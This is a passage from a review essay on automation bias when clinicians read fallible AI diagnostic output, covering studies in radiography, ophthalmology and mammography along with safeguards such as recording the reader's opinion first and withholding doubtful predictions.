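Correct advice raised the trainees' scores by about 22 points and the experts' by about half as much. If the photographs with wrong advice were as difficult as the rest, wrong advice lowered the trainees' scores by about three points and did not lower the experts'. However, the experts left more of their own mistakes uncorrected. The trainees improved more overall (14.2 points against 8.6) because most of the advice was correct.

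Wrong advice was always one grade away from the truth, such as "moderate" for a severe case. This may have made it easier to believe, but it also meant that following it led to only a small mistake. The ophthalmologists may have sensed that something was wrong, because they took 9.3 seconds on photographs with wrong advice and 8.5 seconds on the others. The paper also reports this difference separately for experts (1.6 seconds) and trainees (1.3 seconds). Both exceed the overall difference of 0.8 seconds, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

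*The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis* (Maehara, Ueno and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that expertise can protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. Twenty-three ophthalmologists judged whether the inflamed cornea in each of 60 photographs had an infection or an immune reaction, which affects whether a doctor can safely prescribe steroid drops. Seven were corneal specialists, seven were board-certified ophthalmologists from other specialties and nine were residents. They judged all the photographs first without help and then with AI advice. For 18 difficult photographs, the researchers had edited the AI's output to show the wrong answer.

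Because there were only two answers, the published percentages reveal a minimum number of corrective and harmful switches:

| | Wrong answers corrected, advice right | Right answers lost, advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Corneal specialists | 15 of 27 (56%) | 9 of 76 (12%) |
| Other board-certified ophthalmologists | about 36 of 59 (61%) | 36 of 74 (49%) |
| Residents | 40 of 80 (50%) | 33 of 86 (38%) |

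These are net figures, so any switches in the opposite direction would make the true rates higher. All three groups corrected at least half of their mistakes when the advice was right, but the corneal specialists abandoned far fewer right answers when the advice was wrong. Expertise should ideally have this effect, and a general reluctance to switch doesn't explain it.

Years of experience don't explain it well either. The other board-certified ophthalmologists averaged 7.4 years in ophthalmology and the residents 2.9, yet the board-certified group lost a larger share of its right answers. Knowledge of the cornea seems to have mattered more than seniority. Likewise, a qualified radiographer who rarely interprets images might be more easily misled by the model's errors than a less senior colleague who interprets them every day.

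It is less clear how the specialists' knowledge protected them. Without help, they had been right on the 18 photographs with wrong advice 60% of the time, compared with 59% for the other board-certified ophthalmologists, so they didn't simply find these photographs easier. Perhaps they had better reasons for their correct answers and so kept them when the AI disagreed. With only seven specialists, chance could also have exaggerated the contrast with the other ophthalmologists. The specialists' own loss of accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but it may not have been zero.

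### Do experts benefit less?

Less experienced readers also gained more from AI in studies of skin cancer, as in the glaucoma result. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found the smallest improvement among dermatologists and the largest among other clinicians. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* tested a newer model and found that accuracy rose by 17% among clinicians with low competency, 12% among those with medium competency and 6% among the most competent.

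One reason experts gain less from AI advice is that they have fewer mistakes to correct. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* notes that radiologists were already so accurate that advice could hardly improve their results. But this can't explain the whole difference. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* reports that AI raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% and expert dermatologists' from 84.2% to 86.3%. With AI, generalists therefore detected 79% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed, and experts detected 13%.

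Some of the generalists' gain came from reporting cancer more often, since their specificity fell by 6.3%. The experts' specificity stayed the same or improved, but they seem to have passed up many useful corrections. The qualified radiographers were therefore unusual in gaining as much as the students where the model was right, and the change of question is a plausible reason.

### What a trust rating measures

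All three core studies asked participants how much they trusted the AI. In the 2024 study, reporting radiographers rated their trust from 0 (none) to 5 (absolute) after each heatmap and again after each verdict. Rainey and colleagues calculated how closely these ratings followed the radiographers' agreement with the model and their willingness to change a diagnosis.

They used Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of responses. A pair is concordant if the response with the higher trust rating also has the higher score on the other question, and discordant if it has the lower one. The formula is

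τ = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)]

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T₁ is the number of pairs tied only on trust and T₂ is the number tied only on the other question. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no tendency either way.

Radiographers' trust in the model rose with their agreement with its heatmaps (tau = −0.515) and, more weakly, with its verdicts (tau = −0.309). The values are negative because the researchers scored perfect agreement as 1, partial agreement as 2 and disagreement as 3.

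The strength of the heatmap result is uncertain. The researchers say they excluded answers of "no pathology", which left 144 judgements, but they report 645 responses for this correlation. If the calculation included the other 501, they must have had some code for agreement, and the researchers don't report which. The 12 radiographers also gave many ratings each, so a few generally trusting people could have had a large influence.

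Willingness to switch was coded similarly, with 1 for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 3 for "no", so tau would have been negative if more trusting radiographers had been more willing to switch. It was −0.007 (p = 0.90), practically zero.

Trust may affect switching even if the two are uncorrelated. Radiographers who trusted the model mostly agreed with it, so they had little reason to switch. Those who distrusted it disagreed more often but were less inclined to switch, and these effects can cancel out. Suppose that radiographers disagree with the model in 20 of 100 high-trust readings and switch in half of those. In another 100 low-trust readings, they disagree in 80 and switch in one in eight of those. Both groups make ten switches per 100 readings, so trust and switching are uncorrelated, although trust makes a radiographer four times as likely to switch in a disagreement.

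A fair test would therefore use only the readings in which the radiographer and the model disagreed. The 2024 study has 23 clear cases of this, with at most two definite switches, which is far too few for such a test.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that trust causes people to follow the model. The radiographers gave their ratings after seeing the feedback, so they may have trusted the model because it agreed with them. Similarly, the 19 optometrists who tried a mock glaucoma screening system in *Designing for Trust*, a University of Waterloo thesis, said their trust depended partly on whether the system agreed with their own decision. It also depended on how expert they believed they were, and this belief sometimes led to over-reliance. Confidence in one's own expertise may therefore do little to protect against wrong advice.

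### When ratings and behaviour diverge

The Moorfields optometrists rated their trust in the model after each set of ten cases with AI. When they saw only its probabilities, 13 trusted the model, 16 were neutral and one distrusted it. They trusted it significantly more with the overlay (p = 0.029), yet agreed with its diagnosis less often. More experienced optometrists trusted the model less (p = 0.038) but agreed with it about as often as their colleagues did.

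The overlay result is less contradictory than it sounds because the optometrists rated the AI's outputs as a whole, including the overlay. An optometrist who followed the overlay when it conflicted with the AI's diagnosis was still relying on the model. Carmichael and colleagues suggest that the overlay increased trust by making the system more transparent. If so, it made the optometrists more comfortable with the model without helping them recognise when its diagnosis was right.

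In the 2025 radiography study, trust fell while accuracy rose. The students' average trust rating dropped from 4.1 at the start to 3.4 at the end, and the qualified radiographers' dropped from 3.9 to 3.2. Ten students and six qualified radiographers gave no final rating, but their missing ratings can't explain the decline. Even if all 16 had started at the maximum of 5, the remaining students would have averaged about 3.9 at the start and the remaining radiographers about 3.7, so both averages would still have fallen by about half a point.

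Rainey and colleagues interpret the fall in trust as a sign that participants had noticed the model could make mistakes. Participants could also have lost trust because the model disagreed with them, regardless of who was right. They were right only slightly more than half the time without help, so even a perfect model would have contradicted them on nearly half of their readings. Lower trust also does not rule out using the model's output on a particular examination. A radiographer who finds the model disappointing overall can still check a wrist again because the model reported a fracture.

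Opinions about AI in general don't predict switching any better. In the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, all of the advice came from human experts, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label, but their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two labels. In the glaucoma experiment, about 65% of the expert ophthalmologists had strong hopes for AI, compared with 22% of the trainees, yet the trainees' answers depended much more on whether the advice was right.

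The trainees may have been partly aware of this. In the published questionnaire results, 28% of experts and 15% of trainees said the AI had strongly influenced them, but according to the text, trainees reported more influence. The labels in that row are probably swapped, because its percentages match 18 "experts" and 26 "trainees", whereas the other rows have about 26 experts and 18 trainees. If so, 28% of trainees and 15% of experts reported a strong influence, but the difference was not significant.

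Clinicians' enthusiasm for a tool doesn't show how it affects their decisions, as a survey of Swedish opticians and optometrists illustrates. In *Challenges for Opticians in Evaluating Small Pigmented Choroidal Lesions*, Sabazade, Lumia Michalski and colleagues (2025) asked 29 participants which of 25 pigmented spots at the back of the eye they would refer. Five were melanomas and 20 were harmless naevi, which are similar to moles. Twenty-five participants then tried MelAInoma, a model that scores melanoma risk, and 23 of them said it could improve their referral decisions.

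The researchers report that the model's guidance made referrals more accurate, but they never recorded a referral made with its help. They calculated what would have happened if everyone had followed the score:

| | Actual referrals without the model | Referrals if all 29 had followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 138 of 145 (95%) | 116 of 145 (80%) |
| Naevi | 397 of 580 (68%) | 58 of 580 (10%) |

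Following the model would have prevented 339 unnecessary referrals but added 22 missed melanomas. All 22 would have come from the same photograph, so that number could be very different with other patients. In practice, opticians and optometrists might do better by using the score to rule out obvious naevi while still referring a spot that worried them. They might also do worse, by dismissing a melanoma they would otherwise have caught and still referring most of the naevi. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't test whether more experienced participants had made better decisions even without the model.

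## When showing a fallible model's output helps more than it harms

When a clinic shows its staff a fallible model's output, they will correct some of their own mistakes and adopt some of the model's. Whether this helps more than it harms depends on how often the model is right, how staff respond to it, and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### The break-even accuracy

Let p be the share of cases on which the model is right. Let G be the rise in readers' accuracy on those cases when they see the output, and L the fall in their accuracy on the other cases. The change over all cases is

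net benefit = pG − (1 − p)L

This is zero when pG = (1 − p)L, and solving for p gives

break-even accuracy = L / (G + L)

A model that is right more often than this raises accuracy on balance. The accuracy changes that Rainey and colleagues published in 2025, in percentage points, give these results:

| | G | L | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readers | 13.4 | 4.8 | 26% |
| Students | 13.0 | 9.6 | 42% |
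| Qualified radiographers | 14.7 | 4.3 | 23% |

The model was right on either 57% or 62% of the examinations, depending on which of the paper's counts is correct. Both figures are above the break-even accuracy for both groups.

These percentages are unreliable as safety thresholds. A yes-or-no model that is right 26% of the time is worse than a coin toss, and readers would do better to reverse all its verdicts. They would also see it contradict them on obvious fractures and probably start to ignore it, which would change both G and L. The inputs are uncertain too. Using raw counts instead of averages lowers the break-even for all readers from 26% to about 10%.

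The more accurate readers are without help, the more accurate the model must be to benefit them, even if they all respond to it in the same way. Suppose two radiographers both accept half of the model's correct suggestions when they are wrong, and both give up 30% of their right answers when the model contradicts them. One is right half the time without help, so G is 25 points, L is 15 and the break-even is 38%. The other is right 90% of the time. She has few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose, so G is 5, L is 27 and the break-even is 84%.

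In the corneal experiment by Maehara and colleagues, the break-even accuracy differed between groups of clinicians. If all 42 unedited outputs were right, the published counts give a break-even of about 58% for corneal specialists, 66% for residents and 70% for board-certified ophthalmologists from other specialties. The outputs were right on 70% of the photographs, so the last group gained nothing on balance.

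L also varies with experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how often readers, with and without AI, called brain scans unremarkable when the AI's output wrongly marked an aneurysm on them. With AI, the count fell from 19 of 30 readings to 7 among inexperienced readers and from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

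Even when L is small, showing a model's output may not help if the model is wrong often enough. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared AI with a human as the first of two readers of a mammogram. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. Second readers were evidently more willing to overrule AI than a colleague. But the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and final accuracy was 80.8% with AI and 85.0% without it.

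### When mistakes have different costs

Net benefit as defined so far treats a missed fracture and a false alarm as equally bad. A missed fracture can mean further injury, while a false alarm may mean a needless splint and a second appointment. Suppose that most of the students' harmful switches led to missed fractures, most of their corrective switches removed false alarms, and a missed fracture is three times as bad. L then counts three times:

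break-even accuracy = 3L / (G + 3L) = 28.8 / (13.0 + 28.8) = 69%

The students' break-even point was 42% with equal weights. With the weights used here, the model in the study would have made the students more accurate but still done more harm than good.

The published results by type of examination allow a more direct calculation. After all the feedback, students' accuracy fell by 3.4 points on examinations with pathology and rose by 10.1 points on the rest. In 100 patients, 43 of them with pathology as in the study, that means about 1.5 more missed cases and 5.8 fewer false alarms. The feedback was therefore harmful on balance if a missed case is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. About 30% of the hospital's full set of 268 examinations showed pathology, and at that rate the ratio would be about seven. Qualified radiographers improved on both kinds of examination, so no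 choice of costs would turn their result into a loss. (The change from questions about single images to questions about whole examinations may account for part of all these figures.)

Readers can also respond very differently to a model's misses and its false alarms. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten NHS breast-screening readers to interpret 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with commercial software. The software missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with the software. On the false alarms, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the wrong outputs seem to have helped there.

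AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with AI. The software had marked three places, with suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. These low scores may have reassured readers who would otherwise have worried. The same reassurance would be dangerous if the patient had cancer.

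Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eye movements. On the missed cancers, readers fixated 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without. This difference is small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity, so many readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten readers, and they always used AI in the second round.

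### Rare errors and vigilance

Nearly half of the outputs in that experiment were wrong, as were about 30% of those that the Moorfields optometrists saw. BoneView was wrong on 8% to 10% of examinations at Bærum Hospital. If G and L stayed the same, putting the real value of p into the formula would correct for the experiments' higher error rates. But they may change, because readers who see an error in every third case may be more likely to learn to check each output than readers who see one a week.

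If so, L would be larger in practice than in the experiments. If a skilled reader gains only 2 points when the model is right (G), and the model is right 92% of the time, the output helps as long as L is below 0.92 × 2 / 0.08, or 23 points. The loss was greater than 23 points on the cancers that the mammography software missed.

The same reasoning applies to ambiguous outputs, which made up 40% of the Moorfields cases. An optometrist may take two tall bars as a warning if they are rare, but may stop noticing them if they appear often. Nobody has tested this with the retinal model.

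The best evidence on rarity concerns rare disease, not rare AI errors. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work.

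The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways besides the frequency of cancer, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. But experiments with students show the same pattern under controlled conditions. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites one in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the displays, 16% when they appeared in one in ten, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. She also cites an older finding that readers were less likely to detect wrist fractures when fractures were rarer.

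Model errors are rare targets too, so reviewers may well miss more of them as models improve. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a hint of this among people checking AI agents' work, some of which contained hidden defects. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The extra care after a failure seems to have worn off very quickly, though the numbers are small and checking an agent's work is unlike reading an X-ray.

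According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies. A clinic with an excellent model could therefore lose more when clinicians ignore the model's corrections than when they adopt its errors.

### Recording the specialist's opinion first

A clinic can require staff to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's output. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after giving a provisional answer.

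The second group agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong. On findings where the researchers expected experts to agree, these were the results:

| | Output from the start | Own opinion first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Findings missed, AI right | 11% | 8% |
| Findings missed, AI wrong | 27% | 25% |

By the same arithmetic as before, asking radiologists for their opinion first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong. So it raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. But most findings were absent from most dogs, so accuracy here mainly reflects false alarms. The radiologists who gave their opinion first missed slightly fewer of the findings that were present, which could matter more.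 With so few participants, all of these differences could be due to chance.

Radiologists who had committed to a provisional answer revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Giving a provisional answer did not add time, though, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

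Kunar found a clearer benefit. Twenty people with no medical training searched for masses that she had pasted into one in ten normal mammograms. They missed fewer masses when red boxes marking suspicious areas appeared after their first answer than when the boxes were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. Showing the boxes later also gave people a second look at the image, so some of the benefit may have come from looking twice.

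One argument against this order comes from eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues, which Kunar describes. Readers covered less of the image on their first look if they knew software would check it afterwards, and a provisional opinion offers little protection if the reader treats it as a formality.

Regulators have generally favoured an unaided first reading anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration required readers to view a mammogram alone before turning on the older kind of detection software, according to Kunar, and NICE suggests the same order for fracture software. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a 2026 opinion piece by the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane, calls this order the "cheapest" available protection against anchoring on another's answer. The veterinary results support the word "cheapest", but the protection looks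 modest.

An NHS project may provide a more direct test. The National School of Healthcare Science's *A within subject diagnostic behaviour study using eye tracking* (2026) describes a plan for clinicians to read the same chest X-rays in two sessions while wearing glasses that track their eyes. They will see the AI result before their own first review in one session and after it in the other. The researchers had not collected any data when they described the project.

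### Showing the output only on request

Rainey and colleagues suggest that users should ask for the model's advice instead of receiving it automatically, which might reduce automation bias. This works only if users know when they need help.

Kunar's other experiment suggests that they often don't. Participants who could choose whether to see the boxes asked for them on 34% of images, and did not ask significantly more often when a mass was present. They missed 32% of masses, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but their false-alarm rate was 17% rather than 30%. In 1,000 images, 100 of them with masses, those rates would mean six more misses and 117 fewer false alarms. Showing the boxes on request would be the better policy unless a miss is at least about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be true for cancer. The participants were untrained students, many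 of whom answered too fast to have searched properly, so specialists might use the option more wisely.

Letting readers choose when to use AI can also produce odd habits in routine work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes radiologists who could see the AI's "normal" tag in their worklist before opening a case. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI-supported viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, mostly because it was easier to discuss suspicious cases with colleagues who used the same viewer. As a result, they read the cases they expected to be difficult without the AI viewer. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* mentions that a Dutch team is now comparing immediate display of AI output with display on request.

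### Withholding or labelling doubtful outputs

The break-even accuracy suggests showing ambiguous outputs only if outputs of that kind are right often enough. Suppose a fracture model is right 58% of the time when its stated confidence is between 50% and 65%. By the figures above, a student should see these outputs, but the radiographer who is 90% accurate should not.

The rule assumes that a reader who sees no output behaves as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. They decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. Each clinician decided on the first three patients without AI. For the next six, a random half saw all of the AI's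 predictions. The other half saw most of the right predictions, but a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician replaced the few others and every wrong one.

| Decisions on conditions with a harmful prediction | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

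Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the unnecessary treatment they had caused, but none of the missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among those who had never used such tools in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. The problem may fade with experience, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people.

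Even this result is probably optimistic, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which outputs to hide. A real program can hide only the outputs it rates as uncertain, so it would still have shown "no pathology" at 99.3% confidence for the patient with the injured arm.

A label such as BoneView's "doubtful" keeps the information and adds a warning. This seems preferable for retinal models, because an optometrist who sees two likely diagnoses at least knows what to look for. However, no comparable trial has tested labels, and readers take longer when there are more marks. AuntMinnie reports that the median reading time in the mammography experiment was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. The researchers in that experiment advise developers to set thresholds that minimise missed cancers without adding marks, which is difficult because a lower threshold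 normally produces more marks.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) argues that the model's threshold should suit the readers. A sensitive model could complement specialists who rarely report disease, while a more specific one would suit a clinic where false alarms are the greater concern.

### Overlays that can contradict the diagnosis

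When optometrists saw the Moorfields overlay as well as the model's probabilities, they were right 12 percentage points less often than with the probabilities alone if the model's diagnosis was right, and 6 points more often if it was wrong. On those figures, adding the overlay would improve their overall accuracy only if the model were right less than about a third of the time. However, most of the loss came from two eyes, and each format showed different patients, so the results don't prove that the overlay does harm, but they are a reason to test it further before using it.

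PathFinder, a retinal tool already in clinical use, may create a similar problem. It is built into Zeiss's OCT machines and puts a red marker on slices with suspicious findings. Fong, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, collected scans from 202 consecutive patients at an eye centre in Kuala Lumpur. Three ophthalmologists who were not retina specialists diagnosed the scans using PathFinder and the patients' clinical details. The reference standard was the majority view of three retina specialists, who saw only the scans.

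Thirty of the eyes were normal by that standard. If each of the three ophthalmologists gave one diagnosis per eye, they made 90 diagnoses for these eyes, and 30 of those were of a disease. Twelve of the 30 were epiretinal membranes and six were pigment epithelial detachments. Fong and colleagues suggest that PathFinder detected subtle signs that retina specialists would consider insignificant, much as the Moorfields overlay coloured harmless traces. These counts seem to conflict with their conclusion that assisted readers rarely mislabelled normal eyes.

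The readers also missed disease, with a sensitivity of 57% to 69% for macular degeneration. The reader who agreed least with the standard was "very confident" in 96% of diagnoses. This reader diagnosed 14 macular holes that the specialists classed as something else, mostly membranes that gave the appearance of a hole.

None of this shows that PathFinder caused the mistakes, because the three ophthalmologists who used it never read the scans without it. For the same reason, the study can't support its conclusion that the tool improves diagnosis. The retina specialists were unanimous on only 55% of the diagnoses.

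Hiding the overlay would also hide any evidence that the model had misread a scan. A reasonable compromise would be to show the diagnosis first and let the optometrist open the overlay, with a note that it marks traces of no clinical importance. Many optometrists might never open it, though, since Kunar's participants seldom asked for help.

### Training staff on known errors

Rainey and colleagues recommend that new users practise on cases the model gets wrong, and mention a 30/70 split between right and wrong outputs. They presumably mean that 30% should be wrong, although they word it the other way round. They point out that developers' demonstrations are unlikely to include failures.

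Warning people about a model's errors can help if the warning is strong enough. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told untrained participants that wrongly placed boxes could make them miss a cancer. This mild warning made no difference. A stronger warning, which also told them to ignore the boxes, reduced both false alarms and the misses caused by wrongly placed boxes, and participants still benefited from correct ones. But when only 10% of images contained a mass, the strong warning reduced false alarms and not misses. Warnings may therefore be least effective at reducing misses, the more serious error, when cancers are rare, as they are in screening.

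Practice on a set with 30% errors could also lead staff to expect too many errors from a tool that is wrong 8% of the time. They might reject too much good advice at first and then relax when weeks pass without a mistake. If the extra care after a failure fades as fast as it did in *Looks Fine to Me*, a single training day won't be enough.

Pesapane proposes that readers write one line every time they disagree with the model, so that after a year the department knows where the tool fails locally. This takes little effort, and if staff record their own opinion first, they could use later diagnoses to see how many of their switches were corrective and how many harmful. But a log of disagreements leaves out every case in which the reader and the model made the same mistake.

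A department could catch some of those by adapting Evans and colleagues' method and slipping examinations the model is known to misread into the normal workload. Staff would regularly see the model's errors, and the department could measure how many staff catch when errors are rare. This would take some effort, as Evans and colleagues had to invent names and record numbers for all 100 cases and keep each one out of the hospital's official reports.
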